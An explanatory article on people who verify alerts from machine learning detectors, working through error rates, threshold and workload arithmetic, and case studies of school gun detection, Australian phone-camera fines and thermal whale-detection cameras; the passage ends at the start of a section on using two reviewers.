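# Human Verification of Machine Learning Detections in Deployed Systems

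## What it means to verify an automated detection

In human verification of machine learning detections, software scans images, sounds or records for a target event and a person checks whatever it flags, usually before anyone acts. Schools use it to look for guns on security cameras, road agencies to catch drivers holding phones, and hospitals to notice patients who have fallen. Other systems look for smoke on ridges or whales in the path of ships. Software does the scanning because there is too much material for staff to watch. A person then checks the small share of items it flags, because few organisations want to send armed police into a school based only on a software score.

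### One alert, from camera to police officer

Suppose a camera in a school corridor sends video to a computer, where a machine learning model, the *detector*, scores each frame for how closely it resembles the frames with guns in its training data. Most frames score near zero, and nobody looks at them. The organisation has set a *threshold*, say 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A boy walks past with something long and dark against his shoulder, and the frame scores 0.83. Because this is above the threshold, the system sends the frame as an *alert* to a person, the *reviewer*. She enlarges the image, looks at the object and records a *verdict*, either confirming or rejecting the alert. If she confirms it, the alert goes to a *responder*, here a police officer, who drives to the school. If she rejects it, the alert goes no further.

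ZeroEyes, an American company that sells gun detection to schools and other sites, describes nearly this sequence for its product. A company employee sees an image with a green box around the suspected gun, enlarges it, and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks a false positive. The company says that going from verification to notification can take as little as three to five seconds.

### Counting the errors

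Every item the detector scans belongs to one of four groups. A true positive (TP) contains the target and triggers an alert, while a false negative (FN) contains the target but triggers no alert. A false positive (FP) lacks the target but triggers an alert, and a true negative (TN) lacks the target and triggers no alert. Four fractions can be calculated from the number of items in each group.

- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all items
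- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose 10 people with guns and 1,000 with umbrellas walk past a camera, and 8 of the guns and 20 of the umbrellas raise alerts. The base rate of guns is 10/1,010, the sensitivity 8/10, the false positive rate 20/1,000 and the precision 8/28. The last two are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false alerts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise alerts, while precision is the share of the alerts sent to the reviewer that are correct.

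Counts that cover every stage from detection to fine are rare. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives them for the Australian state's phone and seatbelt cameras. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments. Staff at the outside vendor reviewed 2.7 million of them, the state's revenue office then reviewed 137,000 possible offences, and 114,000 fines went out, including some that the state later withdrew. Vendor staff therefore rejected roughly 95 per cent of alerts. If a referral to the revenue office counts as a true alert, the detector's precision was about 5 per cent, even though its false positive rate was only about 1.2 per cent. The auditors did not treat the high number of reviews as a fault, because it lets people check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves.

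Nobody can calculate the detector's sensitivity from those figures, because the human verdicts cover only the items it flagged. The other 205.7 million assessments have no verdict in the published chain. This is known as the problem of *selective labels*. An agency that trains or tests its detector on such labels learns a lot about false alerts but almost nothing about the phones the detector failed to flag.

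A *miss* can occur at the detector or at the reviewer, and the difference matters. In a detector miss, a true event raises no alert. For example, a driver's phone might lie in shadow and score 0.4, too low to raise an alert. In a reviewer miss, the detector raises an alert but the reviewer wrongly rejects it, as when the phone scores 0.9 and the reviewer mistakes it for a wallet.

### What operators think and what they do

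An *operator* is anyone who works with the tool on duty, whether reviewer or responder. An operator's *trust* is an attitude, the belief that the system will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is what the operator does with the output. Reliance often doesn't match trust. A dispatcher who has little trust in a gun detector may still rely on it completely, sending a car to every alert because the procedure tells her to.

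*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough against other available evidence. For example, a reviewer shows automation bias if he confirms a detection because the software labelled the object "phone", even though the enlarged picture shows an empty hand resting on a chin. *Perceived usefulness* is the operator's belief that the tool improves their work, and it is separate from trust. A fire lookout may consider a smoke detector perfectly reliable but have no use for it because he sees the smoke first.

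To find out how well reviewers check, an organisation can slip in a *seeded test alert*, an artificial alert with a known answer. Airport security has a version of this. In Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends as a model, software inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether he or she caught them. (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions.)

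### Before, during or after the action

People use "human in the loop" for almost any system that involves a person. The term doesn't distinguish between systems by what happens when the person does nothing, which matters in practice.

In the strict sense of "human in the loop", a person must approve the output before it takes effect. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, uses the term this way, as do AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* guidelines. Western Australia's traffic camera system is an example. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras* page, at least two independent adjudicators review each flagged image before anyone decides on a fine.

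When a system acts by itself, a person on the loop watches it and can step in to stop it. If the person does nothing, the action proceeds. The EDPS gives the example of the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver who was supposed to take over if needed was watching a television show on her phone.

The third arrangement is audit after the fact. Queensland's transport department reviews each case before issuing a fine, and also runs weekly audits to check that the software's results agree with human assessments. If auditors choose to sample unflagged items too, they can find detector misses that a live reviewer never sees. But as the EDPS points out, any harm has already happened by the time the sample is reviewed, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may get no correction at all.

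Official guidance often adds a further label, "human in command", which appears on datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, and in the New Zealand guidelines. It refers to broad control over how an organisation uses a system and evaluates it over time, which is a management role that doesn't require looking at any alerts.

The first two arrangements can also overlap. A reviewer who approves every alert because the machine raised it is formally in the loop, but the EDPS regards the resulting decision as equivalent to an automated one.

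### Who the reviewers are

Some reviewers work for the company that built the detector. ZeroEyes staffs its operations centre with military veterans and former police officers. In *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, a company spokesperson told Undark that the screens there stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so these analysts see only what the detector sends them.

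Some reviewers work for the agency that will act on the detection. More often, the review starts elsewhere and the agency takes the last step. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, describes an example from the phone and seatbelt cameras in the Australian state of Victoria. The contractor, Jenoptik Australia, puts flagged images through several stages of human review and subcontracts part of that work. Victoria Police then decides whether to fine the driver.

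A third group consists of outsourced workers, often far from the site. The firm Humans in the Loop describes its model in *Human-in-the-loop pipelines for remote operators*, a set of slides for the Human Factors in Control forum. It works with NGOs to train people from refugee and conflict-affected communities, limits shifts to four hours a day to prevent fatigue, and has each worker monitor several data streams at once. Between alerts, the workers label training data. The firm lists weapon detection and shoplifter detection among its uses, along with a car park where a remote worker checks number plates whenever the software's certainty falls below a set level. The car park reverses the usual arrangement, since the worker sees only the plates the software is least certain about and the rest go through without human review.

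Finally, the reviewer and the responder may be the same person. For example, a ship's captain who receives a whale alert looks for the whale through binoculars and then decides whether to slow down.

It matters who employs the reviewer. A vendor's analyst judges their employer's product, and the vendor may also count the results. In Victoria, the auditors found that the responsible department relied on Jenoptik's own data for some of its performance measures without verifying that the data were accurate and complete.

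### Why organisations add a person

The most obvious reason to verify a detection is the harm false alarms do. A false gun alert can put a school into lockdown and bring in armed officers who expect to meet a shooter. Repeated false alarms also wear out the people who receive them. A security director who uses ZeroEyes told SecurityInformed that staff in a neighbouring district, which had bought a different gun detector, got so many false positives that they ended up ignoring the alarms. This is a satisfied customer's second-hand story in the trade press, so it deserves some caution, but the same thing is known to happen with other alarm systems.

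Verifying a detection can also require context. ZeroEyes (2026) says that its analysts check whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who else might be at risk. A score for the presence of a gun does not settle any of these questions, and even a reviewer may lack the context needed. Western Australia had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines with its new cameras when WhichCar, a motoring publication, reported that about 5,700 of them, or 7 per cent, had been withdrawn after drivers disputed them. Police were having trouble proving that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted. AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* adds that the state waived some fines where one driver had received several on the same day for the same offence. Neither reason has much to do with whether the image shows an unfastened belt. Two adjudicators can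 correctly confirm a detection and the fine can still be unfair, because the image does not show what the driver knew.

The last reason is accountability. ZeroEyes writes in *Trusted by Design* (2025) that "No one trusts a machine to make the final call." Langer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, by people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But the person named as responsible can also be a convenient person to blame. The EDPS warns against using operators as scapegoats, and argues that when a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system allowed such a burden of alerts.

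### What the check can add

A reviewer who sees only alerts can improve accuracy only by removing false ones. She cannot recover an event that raised no alert. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate while a gun detection system from the company Omnilert was running. Omnilert told Undark that the shooter had not brandished the weapon within view of the cameras running the software, so a reviewer would have had no alert to check. Verification can therefore raise the precision of the alerts that reach responders, but it cannot directly raise the sensitivity of the whole chain, and it lowers sensitivity when reviewers reject a true alert, as they sometimes will. It may raise sensitivity indirectly, because an organisation with people to screen out false alerts can set a lower detection threshold.

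It can be hard to agree on whether reviewers remove false alerts, as a case from December 2025 shows. *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (Washington Post, 2025) reported that ZeroEyes had alerted police to a suspected rifle at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. The school locked down and an officer searched the classrooms. Police dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument. It was a clarinet, held by a student in military costume for a dress-up day. ZeroEyes says that trained employees review alerts before they go out, but the dispatchers who questioned this one had no formal part in that review.

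The company denies that it made an error. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the newspaper that the student held the clarinet like a rifle and that sending police was better than not sending them. That policy is defensible, but it changes the reviewer's question from "is this a gun?" to "could this be a gun?". A reviewer answering the second question will confirm many more harmless objects. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union thinks the situation itself pushes reviewers that way, because someone who gets a computer alert for a gun, when seconds may be critical, will lean towards calling the object a weapon.

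Vendors' general claims do not help much here. In April 2026, four months after the clarinet incident, ZeroEyes claimed on its website that human verification "ensures zero false positives". By June it had changed the wording to "minimizes false positives", which is more believable but much harder to test.

A verification process can work as designed without anyone knowing what it achieves. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that the state's process for verifying images was working as intended, but that the responsible department does not know whether the camera programme reduces accidents, injuries or deaths.

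The EDPS says that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. A human check adds safety when it keeps false alarms from reaching responders without rejecting too many true events or delaying the response by too many seconds. If reviewers mostly confirm whatever the detector sends them, the check only appears to add safety. Both kinds of check look the same on an organisation chart, so each deployed system needs to be examined to see which it has.

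## How the threshold and the rarity of the target set the reviewers' workload

The detector's threshold and the base rate of its target largely determine how many alerts a reviewer gets and how many of them are real. The reviewer controls neither the threshold, which the organisation chooses, nor the base rate, which is very low for targets such as guns in schools or whales in shipping lanes. Anyone who knows both, along with the detector's error rates, can work out the size of the queue in advance, and it is often much larger than the error rates suggest.

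### Why most alerts are false

Call the number of items scanned N, the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. The detector then raises N × b × s true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

Precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If a system scans 1,000,000 clips a day and 100 contain the target, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.001 catches 90 of the 100 true events. It also raises about 1,000 false alerts on the other 999,900 clips. Precision is therefore 90 out of 1,090, or about 8 per cent, even though the detector correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of harmless clips. At 30 seconds an alert, the reviewers need about 9 hours to get through the day's queue.

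Now suppose the organisation raises the threshold, so that sensitivity falls to 0.80 and the false positive rate to 0.0002.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 80 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 29% |
| Review time | about 9 hours | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Detector misses | 10 | 20 |

The stricter threshold saves almost seven hours of work a day and loses ten true events. The lower threshold adds 810 alerts, of which only 10 are true, so reviewers spend about 40 minutes on each extra event they find. For an organisation thinking of lowering its threshold, the 1.2 per cent precision of the added alerts is more relevant than the 8 per cent average, which includes the easy detections it would have had anyway.

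Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the million clips contained 10,000 true events instead of 100, the detector with the lower threshold would have a precision of 90 per cent. If they contained a single true event, its precision would be below 0.1 per cent. On a test set in which half the clips show the target, it would reach 99.9 per cent. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a vendor's precision figure without knowing how common the target was in the vendor's test.

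The number of false alerts, by contrast, is about 1,000 whether there are 100 true events in a day or one. When the target is rare, the workload is close to N × f, so reviewers are about as busy on days without true events as on days with them. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly b × s, or 0.00009 in this example.

School gun detection needs much lower rates than that. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, writes that staff at Omnilert review alerts above a set threshold before school security personnel receive them, and that Baltimore County's school district has connected the system to more than 7,000 cameras. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each camera supplies one clip every ten seconds for eight hours. That makes about 20 million clips a day, and a false positive rate of 0.001 would produce 20,000 false alerts. To bring them down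 to 20 a day, the rate would have to be one in a million. (Grouping helps a little. A student who carries an umbrella past one camera for a minute fills six clips, and software can combine these into one alert.)

Daily totals also don't show when alerts arrive. If the 1,090 alerts in the first example arrive evenly over 24 hours, one person at a time can easily handle them. If they arrive evenly over an eight-hour school day, each hour's alerts take 68 minutes to check. A lone reviewer would be more than an hour behind by the end of the day, which is too long a delay for a gun alert.

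### Where to set the threshold

Decision theory has a standard rule for this. Start with a system that has no reviewer, so that every alert sends the police. A clip has probability p of containing the target. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, and treat correct decisions as free. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and raising none has an expected cost of p × M. The alert is the cheaper choice when

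p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert whenever the probability p that the target is present is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. It will therefore raise many alerts that are probably false.

A detector's score is usually not the probability p used in this rule. The frame that scored 0.83 in the school corridor may have far less than a 1 per cent chance of showing a gun, if guns are rare enough there. An organisation can estimate the probability by checking what share of past alerts with similar scores were real.

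The harms of misses and false alarms are harder to estimate. If someone considers a missed school shooting as bad as 100,000 false lockdowns, the rule would have them accept a lockdown for every clip with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing a gun. No school could operate that way. The rule fails here because it treats F, the harm of a false lockdown, as fixed. The fiftieth false lockdown of a term does more harm than the first, if only because people stop taking lockdowns seriously.

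### Why a reviewer lowers the best threshold

When a reviewer checks the detector's alerts before they reach the police, a false alert that she rejects wastes only her time. It is therefore worth sending her clips that would never justify a police response on their own.

How far the threshold should fall depends on how well she checks. Let c be the cost of one review, r the probability that she confirms a true alert, and q the probability that she wrongly confirms a false one. Sending her a clip always costs c. If the clip contains the target, there is a further expected cost of (1 − r) × M, because she may reject it. If it doesn't, the further cost is q × F. Setting this against the p × M that the organisation risks by raising no alert gives a new rule, which is to send the clip when

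p > (c + q × F) / (r × M + q × F)

Suppose that a review costs 1 unit, a false police response 1,000 and a miss 20,000. Without a reviewer, the organisation should alert when the probability that a detection is real exceeds 4.8 per cent, as before. A perfect reviewer reduces this threshold by a factor of almost a thousand, to 0.005 per cent. A reviewer who confirms 90 per cent of true alerts and 5 per cent of false ones reduces it by a factor of about 17, to about 0.28 per cent. Her time hardly affects this result, because each false alert costs 1 unit to review and an average of 50 units in police responses that she should have prevented.

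In the worked example, the lower threshold produces 810 alerts that the higher one does not. Given the costs above, their 1.2 per cent chance of being true is too low to justify sending police but high enough to justify having the fallible reviewer check them.

| Arrangement | False alarms reaching police | True events missed | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold, no reviewer | 200 | 20 | 600,000 |
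| Lower threshold, no reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 1,200,000 |
| Stricter threshold, reviewer | 10 | 28 | about 570,000 |
| Lower threshold, reviewer | 50 | 19 | about 431,000 |

The best arrangement is the lower threshold with a reviewer. Compared with the stricter threshold and no reviewer, it cuts false police responses from 200 to 50 and misses one fewer event, although the reviewer wrongly rejects 9 true alerts. An organisation that adds reviewers but keeps the stricter threshold misses 28 events instead of 20, because the reviewers reject some true alerts and the detector sends them no additional ones.

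Human review lowers the best threshold only when r − q is greater than c/F + c/M, which is about 0.001 here. A reviewer who approves every alert fails to meet even this low bar, because r and q are both 1, and lowering the threshold would simply send more false alarms to the police. The calculation also assumes that r, q and c stay the same as the queue grows, which is optimistic. Once reviewers fall behind, each extra alert delays the ones after it, and a review then costs much more than 30 seconds of pay.

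### Queensland's cameras, stage by stage

Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras use a detector that flags many images, which people then review in several rounds. In 2024, the software made 208.4 million assessments, which led to 2.7 million vendor reviews, 137,000 referrals and 114,000 fines. The assessments came from 9 portable devices and 12 fixed lanes, according to the Queensland Audit Office. If each vendor review took 30 seconds, the vendor's staff spent about 22,500 hours on them, or 62 hours for every day of the year, and looked at about 24 images for each fine. At the revenue office, two people review each referred case.

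The detector's false positive rate, a little over 1 per cent, is about twelve times the rate in the worked example. The state can accept this rate because a false alert takes only a moment of a vendor employee's time. A wrong fine causes much more trouble for the driver, who has to dispute it, and for the office that handles the dispute.

The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, and drivers can contest a fine in court, so the figure is not a count of true detections. Whether the revenue office issues a fine is also a separate question from whether the picture shows a phone, so some of the 23,000 cases that ended without a fine may have been real offences. The software can assess the same photo for both a phone and a seatbelt, so the first number in the chain is not a count of vehicles.

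The auditors list inadequate human involvement among the programme's ethical risks and count human review among the controls that support accuracy and fairness. But they concluded that the transport department still needs to assess whether its controls are complete and effective. The 95 per cent rejection rate shows that vendor staff aren't simply approving every alert, but it doesn't measure how many of the roughly 2.6 million images they rejected showed real offences.

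### A year of alerts and no weapon

At the entrances to Baltimore City's high schools, much of the burden of a false alert falls on students, who wait while a member of staff finds out what set off the scanner. The Evolv scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields and AI to judge objects in bags or under clothing by their material, size and shape, according to Undark.

CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city* reported figures that school officials gave to a city council committee. The scanners handle 14,000 entries each morning at 27 schools, and roughly 30 per cent raise an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The officials said the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

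WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* covers the same hearing, but reports that the scanners found no *guns* in the previous year, which does not rule out knives, and attributes the 14,000 entries to a pilot. CBS's account of the 14,000 entries seems more likely, because the district's six-school pilot recorded only about 73,000 scans in total. With 53 scanners, the number WCBM gives, each would raise about 80 alerts a morning. At 30 seconds an alert, checking them would take 40 minutes per scanner, presumably mostly in the rush before the first lesson.

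The district had reason to expect something like this. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* reported that the pilot's 73,000 scans led to more than 17,500 alerts and 10 weapons. The article calls this 1 per cent of alerts, but 10 in 17,500 is about 0.06 per cent. Staff at the door would check 100 students for each weapon at the first rate and 1,750 at the second. The district's chief operating officer told television station WMAR that the schools had learned they needed to pay attention to the scanners' "levels of sensitivity", which suggests the district knew the setting was part of the problem.

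If CBS's account is right, the scanners' precision over that school year was zero. Their sensitivity is unknown. The district's chief of staff, Alison Perkins-Cohen, told the committee that the system seems to work as a deterrent, since it isn't finding many weapons. That may be true, but the count would also be zero if the scanners missed every weapon, so it can't be evidence for deterrence without some other measure of how many weapons are in the schools. There is some reason to worry that the scanners miss weapons. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed to detect weapons in several instances while flagging harmless belongings. Education Week (2023) also cites a Vice News investigation that reported that officials in another district had got a Glock handgun through the scanners undetected.

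Alert rates can differ widely between sites, even with equipment from the same maker. According to a report on ArcaMax, a news site, an Evolv pilot in New York's subway found 12 knives and no firearms in 3,000 searches, and raised 118 false alerts. About 4 per cent of searches there raised an alert, compared with 24 per cent in the Baltimore pilot. New York may have used a different setting, and subway passengers probably carry fewer laptops than students do. The New York pilot's precision was about 9 per cent if knives count as targets and zero if only guns do.

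A school can also reduce false alerts without changing the threshold, by changing what students carry through the scanner. Education Week reported that administrators in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a North Carolina district that also uses Evolv, made videos telling students to hand items such as umbrellas to staff before walking through. Unlike a stricter threshold, this shouldn't make the scanner any more likely to miss a gun.

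### What never reaches the reviewer

Lowering the threshold recovers true events that scored just below it, but not events that the detector could not score at all. The sensitivity of a camera system in use is the share of events that happen in view of a camera running the software, multiplied by the share of those that the detector catches. If half of all guns appear in view and the detector catches 90 per cent of those, the system catches 45 per cent of all guns, however good its reviewers are.

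The Antioch High School shooting of January 2025, in which Omnilert's detector raised no alert for the shooter's gun, shows how much the first number can matter. Omnilert told WPLN News, for *He survived the Antioch High School shooting*, that the district ran its software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, where the shooting took place, and it was pointing at another part of the room. The company also believes the student kept the gun hidden until he began to shoot. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark, so even an immediate alert would have left a reviewer and the police almost no time to respond.

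The school district explained the failure differently. *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa's report for CNN, says that the district had spent about $1 million on the software and that, by the district's account, the shooter was too far from the cameras. The two explanations call for different remedies. A distant gun takes up only a few pixels and may get a low score, so a lower threshold or a sharper camera might have helped. If the gun was outside the picture, as Omnilert maintains, lowering the threshold would not have helped, and the district needed to run the software on more cameras or point the cameras elsewhere. Omnilert has an interest in its version, which puts the fault in the district's choices, and it is also defending a lawsuit by a wounded student. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*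 reports that the complaint alleges the system was installed and operational at the time.

Omnilert adds that the same cafeteria camera did raise alerts later that day, when police officers arrived with their guns drawn, and offers this as proof that the system worked. If its account is right, a reviewer checking that camera's alerts would have correctly confirmed the officers' guns, but no alert would have shown her the gun that killed a student.

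## How a reviewer checks an alert

A reviewer judges an alert from what the system shows her. At ZeroEyes this is a still image with a green box around the suspected gun. Other systems show a short clip, a position on a map or the detector's score. The screen's design also determines whether she can consult anything else, which verdicts she can give, how long she has, and what the organisation can later find out about her decision.

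Thermal cameras used to detect whales near ships are a good case study because their developers have described almost every step of the human check and have published measurements of an early detector without one.

### From a whale's breath to the bridge

A surfacing whale breathes out a plume of warm, wet air, called a blow, which is visible for only a few seconds. The blow is typically at least 2°C warmer than the sea, according to *How AI is Saving Whales*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, so a thermal camera can detect it even at night. WhaleSpotter, a spin-off from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts, sells a system built around such cameras.

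Birds, boats and breaking waves also show up on a thermal camera. According to WHOI's *Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution collaborates with Matson Navigation Company* (2024), the developers trained the detector to filter them out, using examples of all three and of whales. The detector runs on a computer near the camera because sending all the video ashore would take too long. When it classifies something as a whale, the system sends a short clip to a data centre on land, along with the position, bearing and time of day.

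A specialist then watches the clip. WhaleSpotter's reviewers all used to work as marine mammal spotters on ships, according to Inside Climate News. Daniel Zitterbart, the company's chief scientist, told the outlet that they tell the AI whether it is right or wrong, and he mentioned no third option. Mongabay's *Pilot project in San Francisco Bay aims to help ships* (2026) adds that the reviewer helps identify the species when possible. This is harder than confirming a whale because the blows and bodies of different species look similar in infrared, according to *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) for North Atlantic Right Whale Detection* (Kirsch, Weber and Adams, 2025), a report for the US ocean agency NOAA. Some systems add an ordinary colour camera to help with this. WhaleSpotter's devices have one, though it can't be much use in the dark.

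The captain gets an alert, in an app on the bridge, only if the reviewer confirms the clip. In its slides, WhaleSpotter also mentions a map, a list of encounters, a daily email and a table that customers can download. Anyone assessing the reviewers would need the rejected clips and the review times, but the company doesn't say whether the table includes them.

Accounts differ on how long a review takes. WHOI reports 15 seconds and The Batch about 30, while Nautilus, a science magazine, reports up to a minute for the expert to check the clip and forward the alert. The figures may cover different parts of the process. In an interview transcribed on the website FindTube, an unnamed speaker says that reviewers check the first detection in each new encounter with whales, which takes 30 seconds at the start and 6 seconds by the second blow.

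A check uses up a larger share of the warning time when the whale is closer. A ship at 20 knots covers about 620 metres a minute. If the camera picks up a blow 6.5 kilometres ahead, the ship needs ten and a half minutes to reach the spot, so a one-minute check uses up about a tenth of the warning time. But Kirsch and colleagues report that difficult conditions can reduce the reliable range to 1 kilometre or less. The ship covers 1 kilometre in 97 seconds, so a one-minute check would use up more than 60 per cent of the warning time, and a 15-second check about 15 per cent.

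### The Matson ships and San Francisco Bay

Matson, a shipping company based in Hawaii, committed $1 million to WHOI's research and put the cameras on three of its ships. In October 2024 WHOI reported 1,169 verified detections of whales and dolphins in the three months since one of the ships, the *Manulani*, began using the system. That is about 13 a day, which a reviewer can easily handle. WHOI did not report how many clips the reviewers rejected, so the detector's precision is unknown.

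The same announcement states that human verification "ensures that the captains never receive false alerts", but Nautilus later reported that Matson's ships were not yet receiving alerts in real time. If so, the trial could test whether the camera found whales from a large moving ship and whether people ashore could check the clips, but not how often a captain would get a false alert. Matson then ordered four more units. Its chairman, Matt Cox, says in The Maritime Executive's *Matson Partners with WhaleSpotter to Commercialize Breakthrough Whale Detection* that crews are already using the system and that it now meets the company's "zero-false-alert requirements".

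In San Francisco Bay, where 21 gray whales died in 2025, the cameras went live in May 2026. One is on a Coast Guard station on Angel Island and the other is on a passenger ferry. Before this, the Coast Guard relied on daytime sightings by people on vessels, according to OPB's *Whales are showing up in San Francisco Bay* (2026). Now a WhaleSpotter specialist reviews each detection before any alert goes out, according to UC Santa Barbara's *New AI system uses cameras and thermal sensors to steer ships clear*. Scientists at the university then mark the whale's location on a public map, and the Coast Guard's Vessel Traffic Service can warn ships by radio. The ferry operator's rules on distance and speed apply to any confirmed whale, so a ferry captain can act before anyone identifies the species.

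The system made more than 6,000 detections in its first ten days and more than 16,900 by early July, according to Inside Climate News. These can't all be different whales. The camera can detect the same whale each time it blows, and one study followed just 114 gray whales that entered the bay between 2018 and 2025. *How AI is Saving Whales* nevertheless describes an early total as 6,600 whales.

Reviewing 600 detections a day at 30 seconds each would take five hours. Reviewers have much less to do if they check only the first detection in each encounter, as the FindTube speaker describes, but a mistake about that detection could then carry over to the rest of the encounter.

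### What "zero false positives" could mean

WhaleSpotter advertises "near ZERO false alerts" in its slides. Laser Focus World's *AI-aided thermal infrared detection system prevents whale deaths* reports, citing the team, that the system essentially ensures zero false positives. *Whale aware!* (2025), an article in WHOI's own magazine, Oceanus, claims more than 50,000 detections in 2024 "with zero false alarms". Inside Climate News quotes the company as promising "99% efficacy", and The Batch reports 99 per cent accuracy.

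These claims can't all describe the share of alerts that are correct, because if 1 per cent of 50,000 alerts were false, there would be 500 false alarms. Neither article defines the 99 per cent, which could also be the share of whales detected or the share of all clips classified correctly. That last measure would be almost useless if fewer than one clip in a hundred showed a whale, because a detector that never raised an alert would also score above 99 per cent.

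Another problem with the claim of zero false alarms is that a false alarm is counted only if somebody discovers it. If a reviewer mistakes a distant bird for a whale, the bird is recorded as a verified detection. The captain often can't correct the mistake, because he may not be able to see a blow four miles away at night, and a real whale may have dived by the time he gets there. To find her errors, the company would need a second source, such as observers with binoculars or another expert who judges the same clips without knowing her verdict.

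Zitterbart, Kindermann and colleagues (2013) ran a test of this kind on the early detector in *Automatic Round-the-Clock Detection of Whales for Mitigation from Underwater Noise Impacts*. They put a thermal camera on the German research ship *Polarstern* and compared its detections with sightings by trained observers on board. Within 5 kilometres, the detector found 82 per cent of the 303 blows the observers recorded. The observers saw only about 63 per cent of the blows the detector found. The detector also raised about six false alerts an hour, often because of birds. These came in bursts, with none in 45 per cent of two-hour watches but sometimes more than one a minute when there were flocks of birds or floating ice.

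The 82 per cent probably overstates the detector's sensitivity, because the count leaves out blows that both the observers and the detector missed. The test wasn't independent, since the authors declared a pending patent and a licensing deal for the software. It also used a different camera and an older kind of model than the system WhaleSpotter sells today, and took place mostly in cold water, so the results may not hold for the current system.

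The 2013 rate of six false alerts an hour, or 144 a day on one ship, explains why the developers wanted a human check. WhaleSpotter has installed its system on more than 100 ships and land sites. If each produced false alerts at that rate, and each alert took 30 seconds to review, the false alerts alone would keep five reviewers busy around the clock. The current detector probably has a lower rate, but the company gives none in its slides.

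In a more recent assessment, Kirsch and colleagues at the non-profit MITRE write that automated infrared detectors have high false positive rates and often need a person to validate their detections. But they assessed the technology as a whole, not the alerts that WhaleSpotter's reviewers confirm. They also found no documented study of a ship using an onboard detection to avoid a whale, so it is unclear what supports WhaleSpotter's claim to reduce the risk of strikes by 90 to 99 per cent. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, there is no standard way to measure how well such monitoring systems work. Neither WhaleSpotter's slides nor the articles in Inside Climate News, Nautilus and Laser Focus World cite an independent test of the company's confirmed alerts.

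Zitterbart told Nautilus that he wants captains to receive no false alerts, but he also said, "We cannot afford to ever miss an animal." A reviewer can't fully serve both aims. If she rejects every doubtful clip, captains will get very few false alerts, but she will also reject some clips of real whales. These will probably include faint, distant blows, which would have given the captain the most time to turn.

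### When the check can take hours

Hydrophones, or underwater microphones, also detect whales, but the analysts who review their data work more slowly. Whale Safe, the University of California's whale map, uses a buoy with a small computer that picks out sounds and sends information about them to scientists by satellite. The scientists decide whether any of the sounds are whale calls and which species made them. According to Oceanus, WHOI's buoys and underwater gliders send their data every two hours. *Smart cameras keep lookout for endangered whales* (Hugus, 2020) gives two hours as the delay before regulators get an alert.

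The buoy doesn't give a whale's exact position. Mark Baumgartner, who runs WHOI's acoustic programme, compares it to the flashing lights in a school zone, which show that children are around but not where each child is. NOAA uses the detections to ask ships to slow down in an area where there are right whales. Such a request can last 15 days, so a two-hour wait for an analyst makes little difference, though it would be far too long for steering around a particular whale, because a ship at 20 knots covers 40 nautical miles in that time. A mistake could slow every ship in the area for two weeks, and the request depends on the species, so it is worth letting the analyst take her time.

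Experts can take even longer to check satellite images, because no ship is waiting for their answer. *Where are the Whales* describes software that flags unusual points in an image for experts to label. On three test images, it flagged between 90.3 and 96.4 per cent of the known whales and reduced the area that experts had to inspect by up to 99.8 per cent. The main benefit is less work for the experts.

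### One reviewer or two

In its slides for the Human Factors in Control forum, the outsourcing firm Humans in the Loop offers clients "consensus labeling", in which more than one worker judges the same item. A second reviewer can reduce either false alarms or misses, depending on how the organisation combines the two verdicts.

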